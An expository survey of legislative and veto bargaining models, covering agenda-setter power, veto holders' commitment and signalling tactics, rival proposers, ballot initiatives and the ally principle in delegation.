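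The members don't talk before voting either, so they can't form a bloc or promise each other anything. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining* (Eraslan and Evdokimov, 2019) reviews later models that allow communication, counterproposals and differences in patience. In the original model, bargaining also ends once the members reach an agreement, though real budgets recur every year. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (Nunnari, 2011) studies a committee with a veto member in which each agreement remains the default until a new one replaces it.

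The closed-rule result depends most on the assumption of stationarity, which rules out any response to how members behaved earlier. Baron and Ferejohn showed that without it, a committee of five or more can end up with any division of the sum if the discount factor d is above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)). This threshold is 0.875 for five members and 0.515 for 101.

Threats of punishment can sustain an equal split among five members, for instance. Everyone expects each proposer to offer every member 1/5. If a proposer tries to keep more, a majority votes the proposal down, because they expect the next proposer to give him nothing and reward them for refusing. A proposer who fails to carry out that punishment is punished next. The same threats can sustain a division in which one member gets everything.

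*Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), a set of class notes on the paper, gives the objection that such schemes require everyone to know the full history of the bargaining, which new members could hardly know if d reflects the chance of losing one's seat. Stationary strategies are usually defended as simpler because they require no knowledge of history, but a committee whose members have worked together for years may well remember who was greedy.

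The problem is also specific to dividing money. Cho and Duggan (2003) applied the same kind of bargaining to a policy on a single scale, without assuming stationarity. As the members become very patient, every proposal that can pass in a pure-strategy equilibrium approaches the median voter's ideal point. Members can reject a proposal and wait for a better one, so the proposer can't pull policy far from the median as Romer and Rosenthal's monopoly setter can.

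A member who must consent but never proposes gets nothing if the proposer needs only her vote besides his own, even when members' strategies can depend on past play. Let M be the most she could get, from the start of a round, in any equilibrium in which nobody makes threats they wouldn't carry out. She will accept any offer above dM, because refusing is worth at most dM to her. The proposer therefore never gives her more than dM, so M is at most dM. Since d is less than 1, M must be zero. The other members can't punish the proposer for offering her so little, because her acceptance ends the game.

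## How a veto holder can win more than the fall-back

Most of the models so far assume that the proposer knows what the veto holder will accept, and that the veto holder decides nothing until she sees the proposal. She can do much better if she can commit in advance to what she will refuse, or if the proposer is unsure what she wants.

The policy examples below put the fall-back at 0 and the proposer's ideal point at 1, as in the Romer–Rosenthal model. If the veto holder's ideal point is 0.4 and she uses no tactics, the proposer offers 0.8. She accepts, although 0.8 is as far from her ideal point as the fall-back is.

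### Binding vows

When two people split 100 units, a veto holder can't win 40 just by vowing to refuse anything less, because she would break the vow once a smaller offer was on the table. But if she has signed a contract to pay a third party 40 units if she ever accepts less than 40, taking an offer of 10 would leave her 30 units worse off than refusing. The proposer can work this out, so he offers 40. If both figures in the contract were 99, he would offer 99.

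She has in effect made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of her own. She names the split, and he can only go along with it or get nothing, so her veto works as a hidden proposal. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general idea famous around 1960: a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. (Someone known to refuse mean offers out of anger may not need the contract.)

Ingberman and Yao applied this in *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment* (1991) to US presidents, whom observers often treat as stronger than Congress even though Congress writes the bills. According to Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann's *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (2000), the president in this model announces which bills he will sign and incurs a penalty if he later signs any other.

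The penalty for breaking a vow limits what the vow can win. Suppose the veto holder at 0.4 vows to refuse anything above 0.4, and breaking her word would hurt her as much as moving policy 0.1 further from her ideal. The proposer offers 0.7. That is 0.3 from her ideal, and the penalty brings her total loss to 0.4, the same as under the fall-back. She accepts, breaking her vow and gaining nothing. She would have done better to vow to refuse anything above 0.7, because he would still have offered 0.7 and she could have accepted it without breaking her word. To get her own ideal point, she needs a penalty of at least 0.4. With no penalty, she would accept anything up to 0.8, so the proposer would not believe her vow and would offer 0.8.

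The penalty must also apply in full to the smallest breach. A president who pledges "no new taxes" breaks the pledge by accepting even a small one, whereas a pledge to keep tax rises modest has no clear line. If the penalty starts at zero and grows with the size of the breach, the proposer can always go a little past the veto holder's line. He keeps going until the policy and the penalty together are as bad for her as the fall-back, so she gains nothing from the pledge.

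A vow to veto is also weaker if it can be overridden, so Congress can ignore a president's pledge if it has the votes to override him. To work, the vow must come before the proposal, and the proposer must know about it. If the proposer has already committed to offering at most 20 of 100 units, the veto holder's vow to refuse anything below 40 guarantees that both get nothing.

### Handing the veto to someone else

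She can also give the veto to an agent who is harder to please. Suppose her ideal point is 0.4 and the agent's is 0.2. The agent accepts anything from 0 to 0.4, so the proposer offers 0.4, the original veto holder's ideal point.

Any veto holder whose ideal point lies between 0 and 1 can get it by giving the veto to an agent whose ideal is half of hers. A less exact choice can still help her. If her ideal is 0.4, any agent with an ideal between 0 and 0.4 gets her a better result than the 0.8 she would get by using the veto herself. An agent below 0 would block every increase and leave her with the fall-back, which she likes as much as 0.8. A veto holder at 0.7 should be more careful, because on her own she would get a policy of 1, which is 0.3 from her ideal, whereas an agent who blocked every increase would leave her 0.7 away.

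This fails if the veto holder can recall the agent after seeing the proposal. The proposer then offers slightly less than 0.8. The agent wants to refuse, but she herself prefers the offer to the fall-back, so she takes the veto back and accepts. If she loses something by recalling the agent, the loss works like the penalty for breaking a vow. When the loss is equivalent to 0.1, she can't keep the proposer below 0.7.

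If the veto holder can't recall her agent, it does no harm for the proposer to understand why she chose that agent. He may know that she would have accepted 0.8, but he has to deal with an agent who won't. The tactic works only if he knows what the agent will accept. If he wrongly thinks that the agent shares her ideal of 0.4, he proposes 0.8, the agent refuses, and policy stays at 0.

The outcome is different if the agent is only pretending. If the veto holder tells a negotiator who shares her ideal of 0.4 to act as though it were 0.2, the negotiator will still accept 0.8 rather than lose the deal, so a proposer who sees through the act will offer 0.8.

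### Threats that cost nothing

Pretending may still work if the proposer can't tell that the veto holder is pretending. Cameron and McCarty give an example in which the proposer knows only that her ideal point is either 0.25 or 0.6. He can offer 0.5, which she will accept in either case, or gamble on 1, which she will accept only if her ideal is 0.6. If he wants the highest policy on average, he offers 0.5 when he thinks 0.25 is the more likely ideal. A veto holder whose ideal is 0.6 then gets a policy 0.1 away from it, whereas an offer of 1 would have left her 0.4 away.

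So she would like him to think her ideal is 0.25. But telling him so achieves nothing in this example, because she would say it whichever ideal she had.

Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, showed that talk can carry some information if the veto holder might want nearly what the proposer wants. In his model, she speaks first, he makes one proposal, and she accepts or refuses it. Her words don't bind her. Suppose her ideal point is equally likely to be −0.1, 0.3, 0.55 or 0.9, and the proposer wants the highest average policy. This is a possible outcome:

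| Her ideal point | What she says | His proposal | Her response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | "I'll sign your bill" | 1 | Accepts |
| 0.55 | "I may veto" | 0.6 | Accepts |
| 0.3 | "I may veto" | 0.6 | Accepts |
| −0.1 | "I may veto" | 0.6 | Refuses |

Without any talk, the proposer would choose 1, which would pass half the time, for an average policy of 0.5. A proposal of 0.6 would pass three-quarters of the time, but the average would be only 0.45. A veto threat rules out 0.9 as the veto holder's ideal policy. A proposal of 1 would then pass only a third of the time, for an average of about 0.33. The proposer does better with 0.6, which would pass two-thirds of the time, for an average of 0.4.

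The veto holder at 0.9 has no reason to threaten, since she prefers 1 to 0.6. The one at 0.55 is bluffing, since she would have accepted 1, but her threat is believable because veto holders at 0.3 and −0.1 make the same threat and really would refuse. The policy ends up 0.05 from her ideal instead of 0.45. The proposer also gains, because the average policy rises to 0.55.

Matthews found that talk can produce at most two proposals in this model: the proposer's favourite and one compromise. He notes the irony that the veto holder only ever refuses the compromise. This happens because a veto holder who invites the proposer's favourite intends to accept it, while some who threaten a veto can't be satisfied even by the compromise.

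Threats may also fail completely. There is always another equilibrium in which the proposer ignores whatever the veto holder says, so she has no reason to say anything meaningful. Talk can even hurt an agreeable veto holder. If nobody could threaten, the proposer might play safe by offering a compromise that she liked better than his favourite policy. When tougher veto holders can identify themselves by making threats, he knows that he needn't compromise with her. Even so, Cameron and colleagues found that this model fits presidents' veto threats better than the model of binding vows.

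### A menu instead of an offer

A proposer who doesn't know the veto holder's ideal point can also let her choose from a menu of policies. Kartik and colleagues study which menu he should offer if he can include any policies he likes and she can always choose the fall-back instead. He loses nothing by including his own favourite, 1, and has no reason to offer anything below 0 or above 1. It is harder to decide how many of the policies in between to include, because each makes a refusal less likely, but she may choose it when she would otherwise have chosen a higher one.

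Suppose the veto holder's ideal point lies between 0 and 1, with a probability density that falls in a straight line from its peak at 0 to zero at 1. If the proposer wants the highest average policy and can make only one offer, his best choice is 2/3. She accepts it four times in nine and otherwise the policy stays at the fall-back of 0, so the average is about 0.30. If he instead lets her choose any policy from 0 to 1, she picks her ideal point and the average rises to 0.33, which is better for him too.

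He shouldn't leave gaps in this menu. Suppose he removes every option between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone whose ideal is 0.45 now picks 0.4, and someone whose ideal is 0.55 picks 0.6. Since ideals just above 0.4 are more common than ideals just below 0.6, more people move down than up, and the average policy falls. The same argument applies to every gap, including one just above the fall-back.

Kartik and colleagues prove that the full range is best for the proposer whenever lower ideal points are more common than higher ones all the way from 0 to 1. It is also best if he is sufficiently averse to risk, because a longer menu protects him from ending up at 0. Under either condition, no other scheme does better, even one that offers the veto holder lotteries over policies. Both results require some chance that her ideal point is at or near the fall-back. If he knows that her ideal point is at least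 0.2, he has no reason to offer anything below 0.4.

If we reverse the example so that ideal points near 1 are the most common, he does better by offering only 1. She accepts it three times in four, so the average policy is 0.75, compared with 0.67 under the full menu.

When the proposer's best menu runs from some minimum up to 1, he raises the minimum as the veto holder becomes more likely to agree with him. He fears a veto less, so he gives her less freedom. This is the opposite of the usual result for a boss who delegates to an expert. The boss gives more freedom to an expert who shares his aims because he wants to use the expert's knowledge. The proposer gains nothing from what the veto holder knows, and he offers her choices only because she might refuse.

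A veto holder gains by keeping her ideal point to herself. Kartik and colleagues illustrate this with a salesperson who decides which products to show a customer. If he knows exactly what she would buy, he shows her only the most expensive product she would accept, so every type of customer does at least as well when nobody reveals her tastes as when everybody does. If he knows only that she is rich, and so more likely to want high quality, he shows her a narrower range of products.

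The veto holder's gain from the menu disappears as the proposer learns more about her preferences. In one calculation, he expects her ideal point to be around 0.45. As his uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the lowest policy on the menu rises towards 0.9, the single offer he would make if he knew her ideal point.

Menus and threats both work because the proposer is uncertain about what the veto holder will accept, but under fairly general conditions a menu is better for both sides. When the proposer answers a threat with a single compromise, lowering it makes it acceptable to a few more veto holders, but he gets less from all those who would have accepted a higher policy. With a menu, those veto holders can still choose a higher policy, so the proposer is willing to include a lower one.

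### Refusing more than once

A veto holder who refuses an offer may get a better one if the proposer can try again and is unsure what the veto holder wants, but refusing also risks ending the talks.

In the earlier case, the veto holder's ideal is either 0.25 or 0.6. The proposer might start with 1 and plan to drop to 0.5 if she refuses, but a refusal may also end the talks for good. If her ideal is 0.6, accepting 1 leaves her 0.4 away from it. Refusing leaves her 0.1 away if he then offers 0.5, or 0.6 away if the talks end and she gets the fall-back. Cameron and McCarty calculate that she should accept 1 if the chance of a breakdown is at least 60%. If the chance is lower, she would rather refuse, so he can no longer take a refusal as proof that her ideal is 0.25.

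A veto holder can also gain on a later issue by refusing a proposal on an earlier one. Cameron and McCarty review a model of McCarty's in which Congress and a president bargain over two policies in turn. A moderate president may veto a first bill that he prefers to the fall-back, so that Congress will take him for an extremist and compromise on the second. Congress can anticipate this and may make the first bill generous enough that he has no reason to pretend. The incentive disappears in the last round because he has no later bargain to influence.

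In Ali and colleagues' model of sequential veto bargaining, the proposer can keep making offers indefinitely. One possible outcome resembles a seller's repeated price cuts. A seller who can't promise to keep his price high will reduce it after the keenest buyers have bought. Patient buyers know this and wait, so the price soon falls to what the least eager buyer would pay. In the matching bargaining outcome, the proposer starts high, and the veto holders who most agree with him accept first. He learns from each refusal that the veto holder's ideal is lower than he had hoped, so he offers less. If both sides are patient and the proposer thinks her ideal might be at or below the fall-back, a veto holder whose ideal is between 0 and 1 ends up very close to it, which is about what she would have got from the full menu.

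But the proposer may have a way to avoid this, which Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. Suppose her ideal is either 0.4 or 0.6, and he puts the chance of 0.6 at 80%. If his offers only ever fell, he would end up at about 0.8, the highest policy that she would accept in either case. Someone at 0.6 wouldn't settle for much more than 0.8, because she would know that it was coming. Instead, he can start low:

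| Round | Offer | If her ideal is 0.4 | If her ideal is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just under 0.2 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 2 | 1 | Already settled | Accepts |

If her ideal is 0.6, she refuses the first offer because it changes too little. It is slightly more than 0.4 from her ideal, and by waiting a round she can get 1, which is exactly 0.4 away. If her ideal is 0.4, she accepts. He expects her to accept in that case, so a refusal would convince him that her ideal was 0.6. He would then have no reason to compromise and would offer 1 in every later round, leaving her with the fall-back. The average policy is about 0.84, which is better for him than 0.8.

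A seller can't start with a low price and raise it later, because every buyer prefers a low price and the keenest would buy at once. Starting with a small change works in veto bargaining because a veto holder who wants a larger change may reject a small one.

With many possible ideal points, the sequence of offers is longer. If the proposer's best menu runs from 0.6 to 1, he can begin by proposing no change. A veto holder with an ideal point between 0 and 0.3 accepts, which ends the bargaining, because waiting would bring nothing better. If the veto holder refuses, the proposer makes a series of falling offers that stops at 0.6. He can refuse to go lower because those who would have held out for less have already accepted. He does nearly as well as if he could have committed to that menu from the start.

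Falling offers and leapfrogging are often both equilibria of the same game, and the theory doesn't determine which will occur. Ali and colleagues attribute the outcome to "norms", meaning what the two sides expect of each other. A veto holder who refuses a good offer is therefore betting that the proposer will give way. The bet is safer if the full menu is best for the proposer and the veto holder's ideal might be at or below the fall-back, because patient players then reach roughly the same result in every equilibrium.

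### Persuasion by the proposer

The last few tactics rely on the veto holder knowing her own ideal point when the proposer doesn't. Often she doesn't know it either, for example when a politician must vote on a technical bill. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, consider a proposer who can commission a test, such as a study or an opinion poll, that tells her something about which policy would suit her. He chooses what the test measures but can't falsify the result.

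Suppose the veto holder's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and both sides' losses grow with the square of the distance from their ideal points. She then accepts any proposal up to twice her expected ideal point. With no information, she expects 0, so she rejects every increase.

The proposer's best test reveals only whether the veto holder's ideal is above −1/3, which it is two times in three. When it is, she expects an ideal of 1/3 and will accept a policy of 2/3, so he proposes that. The test works by grouping veto holders who would be slightly harmed by any increase with the many who want one. It leaves her no better off on average than the fall-back, so he again takes the whole gain.

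If the veto holder could privately learn her exact ideal point, the agenda setter would still propose 2/3, but she would accept it only one time in three, and she would gain on average. She is therefore better off with her own analysis than with one he designed.

Persuasion helps the proposer most when he and the veto holder seem far apart. If her ideal can't be below the fall-back, Kim and colleagues find that he does best to tell her nothing, because information would only make the outcome riskier for him. He must also commit to the test before he knows its result. If he already knew her ideal and just told her, she would have no reason to believe him, since he would want her to accept a higher policy whatever her ideal was.

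## Whether rival proposers limit the advantage

Romer and Rosenthal noted that groups who want less spending would gain a great deal by weakening the setter's monopoly, although organising to do so could be expensive. They left open whether such competition would return spending to the median voter's ideal.

Simple models suggest that competition between proposers helps the veto holder if the rivals want different policies, or if each wants their own proposal to win. Two proposers who want the same policy, and care about nothing else, may leave her no better off than one would.

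### Rivals for money

Suppose two proposers each simultaneously offer a veto holder a split of 100 units, and she accepts one or neither. The proposer she picks keeps the rest, and the other gets nothing.

If both proposers offer the responder 1 of the 100 units, each has an even chance of keeping 99. Either would do better by offering 2 and keeping 98 for certain. Outbidding remains worthwhile at every matched offer up to 97. At 98, each has an even chance of keeping 2, and outbidding would leave him with 1 for certain, which is no better on average. The bidding can therefore stop at 98, or at 99 or 100. The responder gets at least 98 units, whereas a single proposer would have left her with 1 at most. In an auction-like experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues, rival bidders also gave away nearly everything.

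This works only if she has both offers in front of her at once, not if the proposers take turns.

Rival proposers limit the advantage even when they aren't equally capable. If one can produce 100 units and the other only 70, the weaker one can't offer more than 70. The stronger one offers slightly more than that and keeps almost 30. Although the weaker proposer never wins, his presence in effect raises the responder's fall-back from zero to 70.

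### Rivals with opposite aims

Suppose that on a policy line the fall-back is at 0 and the veto holder's ideal point is at 0.4. A single proposer whose ideal point is 1 gets a policy of 0.8. Now suppose a second proposer, whose ideal point is −1, makes an offer at the same time.

If the high proposer offers 0.8, the low one can win with 0.1, because 0.1 is 0.3 from her ideal and 0.8 is 0.4 from it. The high proposer would then do better to offer 0.6, and the low one would do better to respond with 0.25. Each can work through this before making an offer, and the only pair of offers that neither has a reason to change is 0.4 from both. If 0.5 were going to win, for example, the low proposer could offer 0.4, which she would choose and the low proposer prefers to 0.5. The high proposer could likewise offer 0.4 against any winning policy below it.

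The low proposer could not have changed policy alone, because she would refuse anything below 0 and he wants nothing above it. He is also much further from her ideal than the high proposer is. His offer still halves the change in policy, because she only needs a rival on the opposite side of her ideal from the high proposer.

### Rivals with the same aims

Now suppose both proposers have their ideal point at 1 and both offer 0.8. If one of them offers 0.7 instead, the chooser will pick it, but he ends up with a policy he likes less and gains nothing from having written the winning text. The monopoly outcome can therefore survive without any agreement between the proposers. Adding eight more proposers with the same ideal point, or several AI systems with similar leanings, would make no difference.

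Another possible outcome is that both offer 0.5. Neither can then raise the policy alone, because she would take the other's offer. But neither has much reason to start at 0.5. Offering 0.8 never leaves a proposer worse off than offering less, unless he expects his rival to offer below 0.4.

A rival who wants the same kind of change, but less of it, helps her to some extent. If each proposer gets as much as he can, the outcomes are:

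| Ideal point of the second proposer | Policy |
|---|---|
| No second proposer | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 or lower | 0.4 |

Proposers with identical aims do compete if the winner also gets something for himself, such as a fee or public credit. When both offer 0.8, each has an even chance of the fee. Either can secure it by offering very slightly less, giving up almost nothing in policy. They then undercut each other down to 0.4, even if the fee is small. The undercutting stops early only if the smallest possible cut would make a proposer lose more in policy than half the fee is worth to him. A veto holder might therefore do better with two hired consultants than with two enthusiasts for the same cause.

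### Competing advice

The veto holder often depends on the proposers for information too. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan study a decision maker who consults experts who know all the relevant facts but are biased. A single expert withholds a good deal of information. Consulting a second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed.

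Suppose a school roof needs $40,000 of repairs. Two advisers know the figure, but both want to spend more, so they have the same reason to exaggerate and the second won't correct the first. An adviser who wanted to spend less would correct the exaggeration, but even opposed experts don't reveal everything if each speaks only once.

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel had applied similar reasoning to legislatures in 1989. In their model, two committee members know what a bill would do and the rest of the legislature doesn't. They compared the open and closed rules with a "modified" rule, under which both members offer bills and the legislature chooses one of them or keeps the fall-back. They argued that a closed rule could draw more information out of a committee whose two members have preferences on opposite sides of the legislature's.

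Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, found instead that a committee whose members have opposing biases can reveal all its information under the open or modified rule, while the closed rule always loses some. If the members share a bias, every rule loses some information, but the closed rule loses less than the open one. The informational case for protecting a single bill from rivals is therefore stronger when committee members share a bias.

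*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which advice from two biased members improved the legislature's decisions, though less when the biases were extreme. When the biases were milder, the open rule's advantage in dividing the gains outweighed the closed rule's advantage in drawing out information.

### What keeps rivals out

Even a small drafting cost can restore a monopoly. Suppose the two proposers bidding for 100 units must each spend 5 on a draft before making an offer. If both write drafts, bidding leaves each with at most 1 unit on average, so each loses at least 4. A proposer who expects the other to write a draft will stay out, and the other can keep 99. The veto holder would gain by paying the second proposer's drafting cost herself, because his competing offer would raise her share by about 97 units.

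Rivals can also collude if they expect to meet again. If two proposers agree to offer almost nothing, each can expect about 50 units per round. One who cheats gets nearly 100 units once, but the bidding war that follows leaves him with nothing. The agreement can last if each proposer values a unit in the next round at least half as much as a unit now. With ten proposers, each expects only 10 units per round, so the agreement can last only if each values a unit in the next round at least 0.9 times as much as a unit now.

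Collusion is harder for proposers with opposite aims on a single issue. Moving policy from 0.4 to 0.8 brings it 0.4 closer to what the high proposer wants and 0.4 further from what the low proposer wants. The high proposer could pay the low one not to make a proposal, but only if he cares more about policy than the low one does. If they have several issues to settle, each might agree not to make proposals on the issue that matters more to the other.

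A gatekeeper can take over the advantage without drafting anything. Suppose the proposers at 1 and −1 must submit their drafts to an official, who forwards one of them to the veto holder. If the official's ideal is 0.6, both proposers offer 0.6 to compete for his approval. The veto holder accepts because 0.6 is closer to her ideal than the fall-back is. If the official's ideal is 1, he forwards an offer of 0.8, the same offer the proposer at 1 would make without a rival.

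Sometimes the proposer has no rival. Garrett and McCubbins (2008), in *When Voters Make Laws*, point out that a local bond measure usually comes from a single public body, such as a city council. In 2006, a hospital district in San Diego County twice failed to get voters to approve a bond, the second time with about 65% support when it needed two-thirds. It then considered extending its boundaries to include residents who seemed more likely to vote yes.

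Several public bodies may also compete for the same voters' money through proposals on separate matters. A Californian can owe taxes to a city, a county, a school district and a water district, each of which may propose bonds. If voters will tolerate only so much tax in total, each body has a reason to ask first, even if it doesn't need the money yet. Garrett and McCubbins call this a "race to the polls". It can leave an urgent project without funds because voters have already approved a less useful one, without ever getting to compare the two.

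### Amendments and citizen initiatives

The right to amend lets a rival make a counterproposal after seeing the first proposal. Under an open rule, a member who prefers 0.4 to 0.8 can move to replace 0.8 with 0.4, and the median voter will support her. Amendments also weakened the first proposer in the Baron–Ferejohn committee.

In about half of US states, citizens can make rival proposals through some form of initiative. Anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law on the ballot, even if the legislature opposes it.

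Suppose the legislature's ideal point is 1, the median voter's is 0.4, and an interest group's is 0. Without ballot initiatives, the legislature passes 1. If the group can put a proposal on the ballot, it becomes a setter too, and the legislature's law stays in force if voters reject the proposal. If that law is 1, the median voter would accept anything from −0.2 to 1, so the group could get its ideal of 0.

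The legislature can avoid this by moderating its law, so the initiative can change the law even if no one uses it. If a petition costs nothing, the legislature passes 0.4, and the group can't get anything lower. If a petition is as costly to the group as moving policy 0.2 further from its ideal, the legislature can pass 0.5. The lowest policy that voters would then accept is 0.3, so the group would gain only 0.2, which is no more than the petition costs. In general, the law can exceed 0.4 by half the cost of the petition, until it reaches 0.8.

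Romer and Rosenthal suggested that their model might fit initiatives, because new alternatives are expensive to produce. If the cost is high enough, the legislature can ignore a group that might propose one.

Gerber (1996), in *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives*, looked for this effect in laws requiring parental consent for teenagers' abortions. Legislatures in states with initiatives passed laws closer to the median voter's preference than legislatures in other states did, even after she controlled for other differences. Her comparison covers only one policy area, and the states with initiatives may differ in ways she did not control for.

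*Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process* (Matsusaka 2012) compared policy with majority opinion on nine issues, including the death penalty, same-sex marriage and term limits, across all 50 states. Policy matched majority opinion 47% of the time in states without initiatives, slightly worse than chance, and 61% of the time in states with them. Where at least 80% of the public was on one side, the figures were 46% without initiatives and 82% with them.

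He then separated the effect of the threat from the effect of initiatives voters had passed. After controlling for opinion, income, education and region, he found that the mere availability of initiatives raised the chance of a match by 9 percentage points. Where voters had approved an initiative on the issue, the chance was 35 points higher than in states without initiatives.

The threat of an initiative therefore seems to matter, but less than the simple model implies. If everyone knew everyone else's preferences, legislatures would always give way before a vote, and no initiative would reach the ballot. The evidence that passing an initiative has an additional effect also relies heavily on term limits, which legislators have little reason to impose on themselves to head off an initiative.

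Matsusaka also found no reliable link between how many signatures a state requires and how well its policies match opinion, although the model predicts that lower signature requirements should keep the legislature closer to the median voter. His measure may be too coarse to show this effect. Each issue was a yes-or-no choice, so the data couldn't show a legislature moving from 0.7 to 0.5.

The threat of a rival proposal can also move policy further from the median voter. Matsusaka and McCarty (2001) show in *Political resource allocation* that this can happen when a legislature has its own policy goals and is unsure what voters want, because it may change policy to satisfy an extreme group.

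For example, suppose the legislature's ideal is 0.5, and it thinks there is a 70% chance that the median voter's ideal is 0.4 and a 30% chance that it is 0.8. A group with an ideal of 1 can propose an initiative at a cost equivalent to 0.12. If the law is 0.5, an initiative of 1 has a 30% chance of passing and moving policy by 0.5. The group's expected gain is 0.15, which exceeds the cost, so it proposes the initiative. If the law is 0.6, the expected gain only equals the cost, so the group has no reason to propose it. The legislature prefers conceding 0.1 for certain to a 30% chance of losing 0.5, so it passes 0.6. If the voter's ideal is in fact 0.4, the threat of an initiative has doubled the distance between the law and her ideal.

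Legislatures can also respond by making it harder for rivals to put proposals on the ballot. Matsusaka (2025), in *Direct Democracy and Ballot Measures*, describes efforts to keep initiatives off the ballot, give them misleading descriptions and raise the number of signatures they need. Some proposals would require signatures from a set share of voters in every congressional district, even though the measure would still need a statewide majority to pass. In 2023, before an expected vote on abortion, Ohio's legislature tried to raise the threshold for passing constitutional amendments to 60%, but the change needed voters' approval and they rejected it.

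Competition may also weaken the original proposer's incentive to draft good laws. *Direct Democracy, Political Delegation, and Responsibility Substitution* (Prato and Strulovici, 2010) models representatives who can put effort into finding good policies. If citizens can correct a bad law themselves, representatives have less reason to make that effort, and elections reveal less about which politicians are competent.

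## When the proposer wants nearly what the veto holder wants

A veto holder who faces only one possible proposer may still do well if that proposer wants nearly what she wants. In the setter model, the outcome is never further from her ideal point than the proposer's ideal point is.

### The smaller of two distances

Let D be the distance between the proposer's ideal point and the veto holder's, and let G be the distance from the fall-back to the veto holder's ideal point. The veto holder accepts any policy within G of her ideal point, since the fall-back is no closer.

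If D is at most G, she would accept the proposer's own ideal point. He proposes it, and policy ends up D from her ideal. If D is greater than G, she would refuse his ideal. The best he can do is go to the edge of what she accepts, or leave the fall-back in place if he likes that better. Both are G from her ideal. So she always ends up

min(D, G)

from her ideal, which means whichever distance is smaller. This is the Romer–Rosenthal formula rewritten as her loss.

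Suppose the fall-back is 0 and the veto holder's ideal is 0.5, so G is 0.5. A proposer at 0.55 has a D of 0.05. He proposes 0.55 and she accepts, which gives her nine-tenths of what she would have gained by writing the proposal herself. A proposer at 1.4 has a D of 0.9. He proposes 1, which is as far from her ideal as the fall-back is, so she gains nothing. A proposer at −0.4 also has a D of 0.9, but he wants to move policy the other way. He leaves it at 0, and she again gains nothing.

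The rule also holds when policy has several dimensions, if both players care only about straight-line distance. With two dimensions, she accepts anything inside or on a circle of radius G around her ideal. If his ideal is inside the circle, he proposes it. If it is outside, he proposes the nearest acceptable policy, which is where the line from his ideal to hers meets the circle, at distance G from her ideal. The same argument works in three dimensions, with a sphere in place of the circle.

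The agenda-setter advantage therefore does almost no harm when the two sides want nearly the same thing. When they don't, the veto holder can still refuse anything worse than the fall-back, but that is little protection if the fall-back is terrible. If G were 5, even a proposer with a D of 4 would get everything he wanted.

When two players divide a fixed sum and each cares only about money, their ideals cannot be close. The veto holder wants all 100 units and the proposer wants to give her none, so the distance D between their ideals is 100 however well they get on. She gets only her fall-back, as in the ultimatum game. The proposer's ideal is closer to hers only if he also cares about her share.

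### Choosing an ally

If the veto holder can choose who drafts, she does best to pick the proposer with the smallest D. Political scientists call this preference for delegates who share one's aims the ally principle. It holds only weakly in the setter model, because all proposers further away than G are equally bad for her.

The principle is less reliable when candidates differ in more than their aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weighs an agent's knowledge against its aims. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box. If he shared her aims and decided for her, she would average about 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value opening the box 4 more or 3 less than she does, so letting him decide lowers her average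 to about 1.92, and she should decide for herself even though he knows more.

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models a principal who sees an algorithm's prediction and then either makes the decision herself or delegates it to an agent with private information. In this model, the principal is never worse off when the agent's aims move closer to hers, but she is sometimes worse off when the agent becomes better informed.

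The principle can also fail inside an organisation. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, considers a legislature that delegates to an agency in which a subordinate sets policy and a boss can change it at a cost. The boss accepts the subordinate's policy unless it is far enough from his ideal to make changing it worth the cost. The cost therefore limits how far the outcome can be from the boss's ideal, as the fall-back does in min(D, G).

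Suppose the legislature's ideal is 0, the subordinate's is 1, and the boss dislikes overruling the subordinate as much as he dislikes a policy 0.3 away from his ideal. If the boss shares the legislature's ideal, the subordinate sets policy at 0.3 and the boss lets it stand. If the boss's ideal is −0.3, the subordinate can go no higher than 0, which is what the legislature wants. The legislature does better with a boss who disagrees with it, just as a veto holder can gain by giving her veto to someone harder to please. Jo also notes that field tests of the ally principle have given mixed results, partly because nobody has a good measure of what agencies want.

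### Where the reassurance weakens

A proposer may agree with the veto holder on most issues and differ sharply on a few. Suppose there are ten issues, and on each the fall-back is 0.5 from the veto holder's ideal. The proposer agrees with her on nine, and on the tenth his ideal is 0.9 from hers. If she votes on each issue separately, she gets her ideal on nine, and the outcome on the tenth is at most 0.5 from her ideal.

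If he puts all ten issues into one package, the fall-back is about 1.58 from her ideal (0.5 times the square root of 10). His favourite package is only 0.9 away, so she accepts it, and he gets everything he wants on the tenth issue. She can't reject his position on that issue without also keeping the fall-back on the nine where they agree. She is far better off than under the fall-back, but would rather have voted on the issues one at a time.

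Herrmann and colleagues reach a related result for an agent whose decisions no one can veto. A principal should let him make every possible decision only if she would rank the options as he does once she knew what he believed and wanted. An agent who agrees with her about nearly everything doesn't meet this condition, because some decisions will depend on the points where they disagree. She can still gain by letting him make only decisions that don't depend on those points.

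The veto holder may also not know D. In the setter model this doesn't weaken her veto, since she only has to compare the proposal with the fall-back. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that D is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 0.9. With G at 0.5, she would end up 0.095 from her ideal on average, compared with 0.135 without a veto. The calculation assumes that she can tell what a proposal will do, but often she needs a drafter because she can't.

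Preferences may also drift, and how much this matters depends on whether earlier agreements stay in force. If a proposer with a D of 0.05 gets his policy adopted and it becomes the new fall-back, then G is also 0.05. Even if his D later grows to 0.9, he can't move policy more than 0.05 from her ideal. But if the policy expires each year and the fall-back returns to 0, the same drift moves policy from 0.05 to 0.5 away from her ideal. She also loses protection if her own ideal moves away from the old agreement.

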